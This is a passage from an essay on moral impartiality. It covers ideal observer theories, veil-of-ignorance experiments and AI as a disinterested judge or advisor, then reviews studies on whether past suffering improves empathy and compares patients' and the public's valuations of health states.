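She may also prefer to give up that entitlement. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison six defendants in every hundred and an AI judge wrongly imprisons two. Under human judges, four more people are wrongly imprisoned so that all hundred can face someone who shares their vulnerability. Many defendants would rather have the AI judge, especially if they belong to a group that courts have treated unfairly. Susienka accepts that some people might reasonably want an AI judge and would not stop them from having one. The right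 is therefore strongest when human and AI judges are about equally accurate, or when the person affected wants a human to decide.

Susienka has another argument that a defendant's consent does not answer. Judges who have to impose each sentence themselves keep asking whether the law is just, and citizens who take part in decisions keep a sense of responsibility for their society. If software takes over, judges may eventually stop asking that question, and citizens may lose that sense of responsibility. Susienka offers little direct evidence for this prediction. Institutions could guard against the loss without giving up the software's accuracy, for instance by having doctors and judges write down their own decision and reasons before they see its recommendation.

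## The case for the disinterested judge

A defendant may want a judge who shares his vulnerability, but he will also want one who gains nothing by convicting him, which is why courts have rules on when judges must step aside. Some philosophers have built theories of morality on this idea of a disinterested judge. They hold that a moral judgment is correct if someone with no stake in the matter would make it under the right conditions. Those conditions are the hard part for AI, because the classic theories require much more than having no stake.

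### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that when we see someone in trouble, we imagine ourselves in the same situation and feel a fainter version of what that person feels. If the two feelings match, we approve of the other person's reaction. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe explains how Smith gets from this kind of approval to a standard of correct judgment. People learn to see their own conduct through the eyes of those around them. They then discover that real onlookers are unreliable, because some do not know the facts and others have a personal stake. Since people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a better onlooker who knows the facts and has no connection with either side.

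Smith thought people need this imagined spectator because self-love distorts their sense of proportion. In his example, a humane European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. From the spectator's point of view, he can see that he is "but one of the multitude".

The spectator has no interest in the outcome but still has feelings to draw on. Smith held that nobody feels another person's pain directly, so a man whose brother is on the rack can only imagine what he himself would feel there. Ben-Moshe points out that Smith later asks the spectator to do something harder and imagine being the other person, with that person's character. A doctor who would not mind having strangers wash her would have to imagine being the stroke patient, who may mind very much.

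An imagined spectator can also share the prejudices of its society. A slaveholder who tries to consider everyone concerned may think only of other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from a universal one who considers every person affected and so can judge the standards themselves. The universal spectator rightly condemns slavery, but a slaveholder who accepted that "everyone" includes the people he enslaved would still have to find out what they were going through.

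### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Giubilini and Savulescu list this observer's six traits:

- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. Firth left out ethical facts to avoid defining wrongness in terms of itself.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can visualize, imagine and use all those facts at once.
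- It is disinterested.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- It is normal in all other respects, like an average human being.

Omnipercipience gets less attention than disinterestedness, but the ideal observer's judgment depends heavily on it. A doctor can know that a treatment hurts for six weeks and think only of the number when she signs the order. Firth's observer would vividly imagine the patient's nights during those weeks, the years she might gain, and what the next patient loses by waiting for the bed. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports that such theories often require an "affective awareness" of how things are for everyone involved. The ideal judge therefore has no personal interest in the case but still has access to people's experience.

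Firth's fourth trait is hard to reconcile with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), he suggested that the observer is incapable of any emotion, and critics doubt that anyone should trust the moral judgments of someone so indifferent. Firth thought that love and compassion help a judge mainly through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and that an observer could have those without the emotions. This works only if someone who cannot grieve can know what grief is like, which is what Jackson and Lewis disagree about. A defender could make the observer compassionate and wise instead, but adding more and more virtues reduces the theory to the claim that the right judgment is the one a perfect judge would make, which doesn't help anyone who is unsure what to do.

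Another question is how ordinary people could know what such an observer would think. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who says that anyone can adopt impartiality by effort alone but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient. Kawall answers that people need only predict the observer's reactions, much as they can predict a bat's without being able to echolocate. This seems right for clear cases such as torture. The comparison is less helpful in close cases, because we can't check our predictions by watching an ideal observer, as biologists can by watching bats.

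A machine with no interests or emotions would start with the two of Firth's six traits that involve lacking something. Its designers would still have to give it the facts and the imagination, and it would not be normal in Firth's sense.

### Two veils

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls found a different way to remove the effect of interest. Their judge is self-interested but chooses society's rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society they will be. The judge can therefore look after themselves only by considering everyone's position.

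Suppose a society of three people must choose between two policies, and the numbers measure how well each life goes.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Policy B | 50 | 50 | 40 | about 47 | 40 |

Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being each person. A rational chooser then picks the policy with the higher expected value, which is the average across the people, so Harsanyi's rule favors A. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave the chooser no probabilities. He argued that, since the choice is binding for life and a bad outcome could be intolerable, it makes sense to choose the policy whose worst position is better, which favors B. He also objected that adding up gains and losses treats separate people as one. Under A the first two people gain 50 each compared with B, but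 the third person receives none of that gain and loses 30.

Harsanyi replied that it is irrational to consider only the worst case. Someone who did so would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls could answer that his rule was for the basic institutions of a society, not for everyday risks. Both men reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance, so their disagreement shows that not knowing one's own position does not determine how to weigh harms.

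The veil also leaves open how bad a life at 10 is. Policy B adds up to 140, so Harsanyi's rule would select B if the third person's life under Policy A were worse than −60. Rawls's rule, which favors the worst-off, would select A if that life were better than 40. The chooser therefore must know what the third life is like, even without knowing who will live it. Harsanyi saw this and asked the chooser to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Rawls mostly avoided the problem by measuring positions in "primary goods" such as rights and income, which anyone can count. But by that measure, a person in constant pain counts as equally well off as a healthy person with the same rights and income.

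### What people choose behind a veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the veil of ignorance with real payments, in experiments that began in the 1980s. Groups of five students discussed several rules for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. Roughly four groups in five chose to maximize average income subject to a guaranteed minimum. Almost none chose Rawls's rule of making the minimum as high as possible. Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum still had to decide how high to set it. In the example above, a minimum of 5 would allow policy A, but a minimum of 20 would require B.

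Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 people. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Some participants first said what they would want done if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, then judged the ordinary version. The exercise raised the share who approved of pushing from about a quarter to somewhat over a third. It also made people more likely to choose the greater good in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real donation to one of two charities. Huang and colleagues found that neither anchoring nor generic perspective taking explained the effect.

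An earlier conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), described such results as "contrary to the Rawlsian account". The footbridge case is a poor test of that account, because somebody dies whatever happens and the worst position is equally bad either way. Telling participants that they have an equal chance of being each person also assumes Harsanyi's version of the veil. The results do count against the philosopher John Taurek, who thought that a lifeguard able to save either one swimmer or five should flip a coin, to give everyone the same chance. Most people who might be any of the six would presumably prefer the five-in-six chance of survival they get if the lifeguard saves the five to the one-in-two chance they get from a coin flip.

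The clearest evidence that a veil of ignorance reduces self-interest comes from the pandemic. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, about policies for allocating scarce ventilators. Older participants usually opposed favoring younger patients, but when asked what they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older, they supported it. Their answers became less self-serving, though this does not prove that favoring the young is right.

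Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the veil of ignorance to AI in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant helping a group in which some members started out better placed than others. The assistant could either maximize the group's total or prioritize the worst-off member. People who did not know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did, and more often gave fairness as their reason. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, after learning how it would affect them. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the choice.

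People behind a veil favored a high average with a guaranteed minimum in one set of experiments, the greater number in another and the worst-off in a third. Much of the difference is probably due to the different options they were given. The experiments support using a veil to make people less self-serving, but they help little in choosing between Harsanyi and Rawls. Also, as in the studies of people born unable to feel pain, all the participants had some suffering of their own to draw on.

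### False neutrality

"Disinterested" and "unbiased" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A judge with no stake in the outcome can still lean systematically toward the wrong answer. Many pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a fingertip, overestimate the oxygen level of people with darker skin, though they have no stake in the reading. A father refereeing his daughter's football match does have a stake in the result, but he may still call every foul correctly.

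On Bernard Gert's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a person is impartial only toward a certain group and in a certain respect. For example, a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be perfectly impartial about the victims' religion. Calling an AI system impartial therefore conveys very little unless we specify between whom and about what.

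The political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argued that people can only reason about real people from some particular position, and that trying to do otherwise is harmful. Members of a powerful group tend to mistake their own experience for the neutral view, and everyone else's then looks like special pleading. Young thought the ideal of impartiality also helps officials justify deciding on other people's behalf. Her criticism is close to Haraway's criticism of the god trick, but is aimed at institutions.

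Susan Moller Okin found a similar fault in theories of justice. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she accused philosophers of false gender neutrality because they wrote "he or she" while ignoring who did the housework and raised the children. Rawls had at first imagined the people behind his veil as heads of families, which made it hard for them to ask whether the family itself was just. But Okin kept the veil, because a chooser who might turn out to be a woman with small children and no income has to think seriously about that woman's life. She described a cartoon in which three elderly male judges look down in astonishment at their pregnant bellies, and one suggests reconsidering "that decision". Okin thought that taking other people's lives seriously in this way requires empathy and a willingness to listen to very different people.

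The cartoon makes a good case for the veil, though it also suggests that the judges failed to imagine pregnancy until it happened to them. Kawall replies to critics of the ideal observer that the theory is an account of what makes a judgment correct, not an instruction to reach one by sitting alone and pretending to be omniscient. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue because other people can often see a prejudice that its owner cannot, and Kawall thinks a believer in ideal observers should happily agree. His reply answers much of Young's objection to the ideal, but it does not help an official or a company that claims to have reached the ideal already.

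### Whether one mind can hold every perspective

David Velleman, David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised a doubt about whether the ideal of a fully informed observer makes sense. They were writing about theories on which a person's good is whatever that person would want if fully informed, but their arguments apply with more force to an observer who must be fully informed about everyone.

Sobel pointed out that what it is like to live some lives depends partly on not knowing about the alternatives. Someone raised in an Amish community who has never considered any other way of living has an experience that a person who remembers ten other lives cannot have. If the observer samples lives one after another, each will affect how it experiences the next. Wiping its memory between lives would prevent this, but the observer would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives,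 and those memories might again affect one another. Rosati argued that appreciating an experience also depends on character, and no single character is suited to appreciating every experience. A person who loves solitude and a person who dreads it will experience a silent retreat differently. Velleman worried that no single way of presenting a set of facts is the complete one. The same facts can be put vividly in a story, a picture or a chart, and people may react differently to each.

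These are serious problems for Firth's definition of wrongness, since an observer who could not exist even in principle would have no reactions to consult. They matter less when the ideal is used as a guide. The stroke patient's doctor has to compare two possible futures for one person, and she can do that better or worse even if she can't compare all possible lives.

Developers could come closer to Sobel's memory-wiping procedure with language models than anyone could with people. They could give separate copies of a model only one party's messages each, so that the other parties couldn't influence them, and then have another copy compare their statements. But that final copy would receive only words, and would need some common scale for comparing them. Velleman's problem would also remain, because language models often answer differently when the wording of a question changes.

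### Judges from outside

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that Rawls's veil is "closed", because only members of the society in question choose its rules. The veil hides each member's position but not their shared beliefs. Sen preferred an "open" impartiality that includes judgments from elsewhere. He drew on Smith, who had noted that even the philosophers of ancient Athens accepted killing unwanted infants because it was local custom. Closed impartiality also leaves out the views of foreigners affected by the society's decisions.

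*Natural and artificial impartiality* adds that Smith's spectators were real people more often than imaginary ones. Participants in an arrangement are always biased about it, so they have to imagine an impartial view, which a real outsider does not need to do. By this standard, an AI system has some claim to be a good spectator of a hospital or a family quarrel, since it is part of neither.

Gudmunsen (2023) takes the idea further in *Artificial Moral Agency*. Individuals correct their prejudices by comparing notes with other people, and science does this on a large scale. But comparison among humans will not expose errors that come from human nature. Adding more humans, Gudmunsen writes, is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Harding, who made the same point about laboratories, looked outside the profession for a remedy, but Gudmunsen looks outside the species. Gudmunsen thinks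 aliens would be ideal, but artificial systems might do in the meantime, provided they had a nature and values of their own.

Current language models hardly meet that condition. Lu describes today's AI ethics as an extension of the system designers' ethics. Gudmunsen also thinks designed systems generally lack the necessary autonomy, and proposes letting artificial agents evolve instead.

Lu suggests what an independent moral view might look like by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using human-designed rules and enormous calculation. AlphaGo and its successors found Go strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. A system that found moral principles in the same way might teach people something. But Go players could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because it won. If an evolved agent claimed that six weeks of pain mattered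 less than people think, no similar result would show whether it was right, and its disagreement with everyone else could come from either insight or error.

Such an agent might still help with noticing and weighing. An agent with no children, country or fear of sharks could point out that people spend far more on preventing rare, dramatic deaths than common, quiet ones, and anyone could then check the figures. It would be least useful for gauging. The more it differed from us, the more independent its errors would be from ours, but the less it would know about how things feel to humans.

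### Artificial advisors and the people behind them

Giubilini and Savulescu ask less of their artificial moral advisor than Gudmunsen asks of an artificial agent. Users would tell the software what they care about, and it would work out rules from their answers and apply them to facts that users lack the time to collect. A user could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Advice that was hard to accept might lead the user to rethink. A strict utilitarian told to give away half of their income might decide to give a third, or that utilitarianism is too demanding.

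This design is useful, but it differs from Firth's observer in two ways. First, Giubilini and Savulescu admit that software would not be normal in Firth's sense, but they say the user makes up for this, since a normal person and the advisor together form the judge. On their account, then, the user supplies whatever depends on being human, and the software's lack of experience matters less as long as the user has some. Second, the advisor would be disinterested "unless specifically instructed" otherwise, so the stroke patient's nephew could tell it to give special weight to his own finances. Experts would build in basic moral limits, such as a rule against advising anyone to steal, but these might well allow biased advice about a lawful choice.

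In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a related way to correct ignorance, confusion and bias in medical decisions, with the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. They too want to build human morality into the AI system rather than have it derive its own.

The public already seems to like the idea of a disinterested machine in some roles. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favorably than humans for enforcing moral rules that somebody else had set, such as a company's ban on forced labor among its suppliers. People assumed that a human enforcer might have ulterior motives and that an AI would not. Earlier research had found that people resist letting AI make moral decisions itself. The five studies do not show whether people's trust in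 AI enforcers is justified.

One reason for caution is that a system with no interests of its own can still serve someone else's. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), which Savulescu co-wrote, describes relationships between people and AI as "layered" because the company that provides the system shapes their interactions. Suppose an insurer supplies the software that advises the stroke patient's doctors, and has adjusted it to recommend cheaper care when the evidence is close. The insurer gains if the patient goes without treatment, even though the software doesn't. Some models also favor their own answers when comparing them with others', so even the claim that a system has no bias of its own needs testing.

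Hidden interests and inherited prejudices require different checks. To find the insurer's influence, the hospital would have to ask who pays for the software, who can change it, and whether its advice shifts when only the cost of treatment changes. Those checks could miss a prejudice that came from the training data, since it can arise without anyone wanting it or profiting from it. To find that prejudice, the hospital would have to compare the software's mistakes across groups of patients, including those whose wishes are seldom recorded.

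## Whether having suffered improves judgment of others' suffering

The man who once had the stroke patient's treatment gains nothing from either decision, unlike an insurer that supplies the software. Many people would also expect him to understand her better than her doctor does, because he has been through it himself. They would expect him both to feel more compassion for her and to judge more accurately what she is feeling. These don't always go together, since a con artist may read his victims' feelings very well and not care about them. Psychologists have tested both claims, and the evidence that shared experience increases compassion is much better than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

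### Compassion after hardship

Batson, Sympson and colleagues (1996), in *I've Been there, Too*, tested whether people feel more empathy for someone in need if they have had the same need. In one study, participants watched a person of their own sex endure mild but uncomfortable electric shocks, which some of them had already felt. In another, participants who had had acne when they were younger felt more compassion when they read about an adolescent with acne, according to Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*. Ruttan and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Christy and Voigt, in which people who had been abused by adults as children were more likely to say they would step in if they saw a child being abused.

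Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, asked a broader question, whether hardship of any kind goes with compassion for anyone in need. They had 224 Americans rate online how severely various adverse events had affected them, including illness, violence, bereavement and disaster. People who reported more severe adversity also described themselves as more compassionate. The standardized coefficient was 0.36, so someone one standard deviation above average in adversity was typically about a third of a standard deviation above average in compassion. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.)

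People can easily call themselves compassionate, so Lim and DeSteno also measured behavior. Participants could give up to $1 of their $1.50 fee to the Red Cross, and the more compassionate ones gave more. In a second study, 51 students overheard a man, who was working for the researchers, say that he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment, then agree to stay for 45 minutes of tedious work. Sixteen students took over some of his tasks, and those who felt more compassion for him worked longer. The coefficient linking adversity to a compassionate disposition was higher in this study, at 0.51, but because the sample was small, the plausible range was wide, from about 0.26 to 0.75.

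The severity of past adversity predicted compassion, but its frequency did not. People with more recent troubles reported slightly less concern for others, perhaps because they were still preoccupied with their own problems. Participants rated the severity themselves, so some of the link may come from temperament. A person who feels everything strongly may remember a divorce as devastating and also be easily moved by strangers' suffering.

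In *Guilt Underlies Compassion Among Those Who Have Suffered Adversity*, Lim and DeSteno (2023) found the link again in three more studies with 350 participants and traced part of it to guilt. In one study, they arranged for some students to open a door into a woman carrying a tray of finished puzzles, knocking the tray to the floor, while other students only watched. Among those who opened the door, students who had faced more adversity felt guiltier, and the guiltier ones felt more compassion. Among the onlookers, adversity still predicted compassion, but guilt did not explain the link.

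Guilt is a good reason to help someone, but the helper learns little from it about what is wrong with them. If guilt makes the former patient visit the stroke patient every day, she benefits, but he may be no better at judging how much the treatment would hurt her. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) tests another way hardship might lead to empathy, in which people with less money face more difficulties, help others so that they can expect help in return, and become more empathetic by helping. If this is right, a hospital volunteer who has never been poor or seriously ill could gain much of the same empathy.

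### Harsher on those who give up

Ruttan and colleagues suspected that this sympathy might not extend to people who fail to get through an ordeal. In their first study, they randomly assigned 54 people taking part in a March plunge into icy water to read a short story either before their plunge or in the week after it. In the story, a man named Pat waits in the cold in his swim trunks, decides that he can't bear it, and leaves. On a seven-point scale, compassion toward Pat averaged 4.60 among people who had not yet plunged and 3.54 among those who had. Contempt averaged 1.90 and 2.98, respectively.

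However, the groups differed in more than experience. The first group answered in a heated waiting room before they had to enter the cold water, and some may have sympathized with Pat because they were nervous themselves.

Two more studies added a group of people who were still going through the ordeal. In one, 135 students judged an employee who became too tired to finish a test that involved memorizing nine-digit numbers. Some of the students had just spent 20 minutes on the test, some had taken it a week earlier, and some had never taken it. In the other, 227 people recruited online judged an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and started selling drugs. Some of the participants were unemployed, some had been in the past, and some never had been.

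| Average rating | Never went through it | Going through it now | Came through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the employee (0–100) | 47.37 | 54.29 | 41.86 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man (1–7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Difficulty of overcoming unemployment (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.48 | 4.60 |

Learning that the test was easy does not by itself explain why people who had come through it were harsher. The students who had just spent 20 minutes on it knew as much about it, and they were the most generous of all.

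The table is weaker evidence on whether survivors are harsher than outsiders. Ruttan and colleagues compared survivors with the other two groups combined, and much of the difference comes from people still in the middle of the ordeal. In the employee study, survivors rated him about 12 points lower than those people did, but only about 6 points lower than people who had never taken the test. The choice between the former patient and the doctor depends on how survivors compare with people who never went through the ordeal, and the best evidence on that comes from the plunge study and a study of bullying.

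In the bullying study, 323 people read about a student whose classmates tormented him. In one version, he loses control and injures the bullies and other students nearby. People who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than people who hadn't (4.89 versus 5.43). In another version, he goes on enduring the bullying. People who had been bullied felt slightly more compassion for him in this version, though that difference could easily be chance. They also rated him more favorably overall, and that difference was clearer. In a third version, he commits the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling, and a history of being bullied made no significant difference. People who had been bullied were therefore harsher on someone who lost control under a strain they had endured themselves, but not on everyone who lost control.

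People expect the opposite. Ruttan and colleagues asked another 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent student more leniently, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never experienced it. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome it.

These studies seem to have no published direct replication, and two of the stories have a flaw, because the man who sells drugs and the student who injures bystanders both harm other people. A survivor who condemns them may remember accurately how bad unemployment or bullying is but think that it excuses less than other people suppose. The plunge study avoids this problem because Pat harmed nobody, but it is the smallest of the five.

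The results are compatible with those of Lim and DeSteno, who mention that perceived failure might weaken the compassion they found. The former patient could be the kindest person on the ward while the stroke patient puts up with the treatment, but the least sympathetic if she seems to want to stop. That is a serious bias in someone deciding whether she should have the treatment at all, because he may see refusing it as giving up.

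### Why survivors forget

Ruttan and colleagues attribute this harshness to survivors' poor memory for feelings and their knowledge that they got through the ordeal. A woman may remember that her divorce was the worst time of her life without feeling the misery again. Psychologists call the effect on judgment the hot–cold empathy gap, in which people in a calm or "cold" state underestimate how strongly pain, hunger, fear or fatigue affects what people do. Together, the faded feelings and the knowledge of having got through make the ordeal look manageable, so someone who fails to cope looks weak. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this accounted statistically for part of their lower compassion.

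People who have endured a hardship may be right about how manageable it is. Ruttan and colleagues point out that a veteran of cold-water plunges who tells novices they can stand the cold is often correct. But the advice can still be wrong for some novices, and a veteran who no longer remembers the cold vividly may not notice which ones.

The empathy gap also affects judgments about torture, which in law usually depend on how severe the pain is. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) ran four experiments in which some people felt a mild version of the pain that an interrogation method causes. These people were more likely than those not in pain to call the method torture, or unethical. Either group could have been misjudging it. In a related law article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein attribute the error to people who are not in pain, and argue that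 policymakers define torture too narrowly because they are comfortable when they write the definition.

If people underestimate pain when they aren't feeling it, that favors judges who are in pain now over judges who used to be. A former patient whose pain ended long ago is in the same pain-free state as the doctor. But it would be unacceptable to hurt members of an ethics committee before each meeting, and people in pain have weaknesses as judges, such as wanting to finish quickly. A brief, mild experience of a harm might still help people who write general rules about it, if they can have that experience without injury.

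The empathy gap also matters for Lewis's view that experience gives people an ability to remember and imagine what they went through. The advantage Mary gains by burning her hand may be greatest in the first few minutes. Someone whose burn healed years ago can still remember and imagine the pain to some extent, and still knows that burns are bad. But if the memory no longer conveys how hard the pain was to bear, it will be a poor guide to how much pain another person should have to accept.

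### Recognizing what another person feels

Researchers can measure compassion by asking people how they feel, but to measure accuracy they need something to compare the answers with. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) showed people videos of young women describing real troubles, such as a parent's illness, signs that a partner was cheating or a bad internship. Viewers rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, worry and guilt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. Viewers also reported how familiar they were with that kind of experience.

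Across four online studies with 803 participants, Israelashvili and colleagues found that familiarity with a similar experience was associated with lower accuracy, although they had expected it to help. The pooled coefficient was −0.37, about as large as the positive one linking adversity to compassion in Lim and DeSteno's first study. The researchers had preregistered the last two studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. About four in five participants in those two studies predicted that people with similar experience would be more accurate.

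Israelashvili and colleagues argue that a familiar story revives the viewer's own distress and draws attention away from the speaker. In the fourth study, viewers with similar experience felt more distressed, and this accounted for roughly half of the loss in accuracy. They also felt more concern for the speaker, which was associated with slightly better accuracy, but the effect of distress was about three times as large. In another study, viewers who were told to first rate how they would feel in the speaker's place were less accurate. Because the experimenters prompted this self-focus, the result is better evidence than the fourth study that thinking about oneself reduces accuracy.

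The main result is a correlation that could partly reflect how people use rating scales. A viewer who tends to choose high numbers would report a lot of similar experience and also overestimate most of the speaker's emotions. *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* (2022), a smaller study from the University of Pennsylvania, is less prone to this problem. Its 77 participants, all young women, watched one woman tell an emotional story and moved a slider to track how she felt from second to second. The researchers scored how well the rises and falls matched the speaker's own ratings, so choosing high numbers throughout would not lower a participant's score. Participants who said they had had a similar experience still matched her less well. They also remembered about three fewer of the story's 66 details.

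Both research teams asked participants about similar experience after they had heard the story. A listener who misunderstood the story could have thought it was more like her own life than it was, and so reported a similar experience and scored badly on accuracy. Her misunderstanding would then have caused the reported similarity, rather than resulted from it. The Pennsylvania researchers also did not preregister their study, and their results would not have been significant under a much stricter standard.

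A study of new mothers avoids the problem, because whether a woman has given birth does not depend on how she interprets a video. As Israelashvili and colleagues report, Sara Hodges and others found in 2010 that women who had recently had a baby were no more accurate about new mothers' thoughts and feelings than women who had not. Women with similar experience did feel more empathy. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage in accuracy. Lim and DeSteno mention in a footnote that the severity of their 51 students' past adversity was not associated with their skill at recognizing emotions.

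None of these studies found that experience improved accuracy. It is less certain that experience lowers accuracy, because the studies that found a loss relied on people's own reports of similarity, and the study of mothers found no difference. A cautious reading is that going through something similar gives people about as many wrong ideas about another person's feelings as right ones.

Outsiders have other ways to work out what someone feels. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues had 161 people infer what new mothers were thinking, to test whether general beliefs about new mothers make such guesses more accurate. A childless midwife has many of these beliefs, which would help her understand a typical mother but mislead her about an unusual one. Asking is more reliable. The Pennsylvania researchers cite work by Tal Eyal and colleagues, who found that people became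 more accurate when they asked someone directly, but not when they only imagined that person's thoughts. The stroke patient cannot answer questions, so her doctor will have to rely on imagination more than most doctors do, and the former patient would have to rely on it too.

### What kind of advantage is left

These experiments count most against the everyday claim that people who have been through something know how the next person feels about it. That claim was never the best argument for the value of experience. The studies do not test Véliz's claim that a judge must have felt some pleasure and pain, since every participant had.

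They also provide little evidence about whether experience helps people notice harm. The women in the videos explained what had happened to them, so viewers only had to rate the emotions that followed. Viewers did not have to notice an unmentioned harm, as Jane does in the logic course example. Tilton's account predicts that experience helps most with this kind of task. A standpoint also takes work, and a viewer who once had a bad internship but has hardly thought about it since has not done that work.

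It is harder to tell whether having suffered helps people gauge how bad a harm is. Someone could mistake a speaker's guilt for worry and still be right about how bad the situation was for her, so a low score for recognizing emotions does not show that a person misjudges the size of a harm. Ratings of how difficult unemployment is to overcome measure this more closely, and the survivors gave lower ratings than anyone else, but the researchers had no correct answer to compare them with. Patients' ratings of their own health are more direct evidence.

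The troubles in the accuracy studies were also fairly ordinary. Perhaps experience helps more with something few people can picture, such as being unable to speak after a stroke. A former patient might know that the worst part was hearing the staff talk over the bed as if nobody were in it. This is knowledge about the situation, and the doctor can act on it by talking to the current patient, even if the former patient can't tell how she feels. So it would be sensible to ask the former patient what happened to him and what surprised him, and to give much less weight to his view of what the current patient could stand.

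Even those memories fade. Ruttan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might keep more of their sympathy if they wrote down their views during an ordeal. They also suggest that a counselor who has overcome addiction could think about how many people relapse before judging a patient who has relapsed. If the stroke patient's hospital had asked earlier patients to keep a diary during the six weeks, it could consult their entries from the third week as well as their opinions years later.

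## Patients, the public and the badness of illness

A national health service can't pay for every treatment, so it has to compare, for example, a cream that clears up a skin disease with a drug that gives cancer patients an extra year of life. To do this, it has to put a number on how bad each illness is, and that number has to be based on somebody's opinion. For decades, researchers have compared the opinions of people who have an illness with those of people who don't. Their results are probably the most direct evidence available on whether experience changes a person's estimate of how bad a harm is.

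### Putting a number on illness

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it provides to judge whether it offers the National Health Service value for money. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains the version of the QALY it uses. On its scale, 1 stands for perfect health and 0 for being dead, so four years at 0.5 come to two QALYs.

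The values come from asking people what they would sacrifice to be well. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* describes the two main methods. In a time trade-off, people say how many of their remaining years they would give up in return for perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 10 of them has valued their condition at 0.5. In a standard gamble, people choose between staying ill for life and taking a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills them immediately. Someone who would accept up to a 30 percent risk of death has valued their condition at 0.7.

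In a third method, the visual analogue scale, people mark on a line how good a health state is. This is quicker, but Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* that people don't have to sacrifice anything when they make the mark, so it may not show how much they would give up to be well.

Researchers seldom repeat these exercises for each drug. Patients usually fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set then turns their answers into a number. In England the weights in the formula come from a sample of the public, so people who mostly don't have bad backs determine how much a patient's back pain counts.

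### How far patients and the public differ

In *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, Peeters and Stiggelbout pooled 40 estimates from 30 studies and found that patients gave health states higher values than people without the illness did. The gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would put the average patient's value above those of roughly 58 percent of the public. It varied by method, since patients' values were about 0.05 higher with time trade-off but 0.01 higher with the standard gamble, a difference that could easily be chance.

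Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the reported differences between patients and the public come from how researchers measure health status. The standard gamble result fits that suspicion, but the gamble may also hide a real difference. People who dread any risk of death will turn down nearly every gamble, whether they are ill or well, so both groups will give values close to 1.

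Patients' ratings also depend on whether they are valuing their own condition or one they read about. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to imagined states. With the time trade-off method, patients rated those states lower than the public did. Patients gave higher values than the public when they rated their own state and the public imagined one. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call higher ratings of one's own health on the EQ-5D a "near-universal finding". So being ill does not seem to make people think illness in general is less bad.

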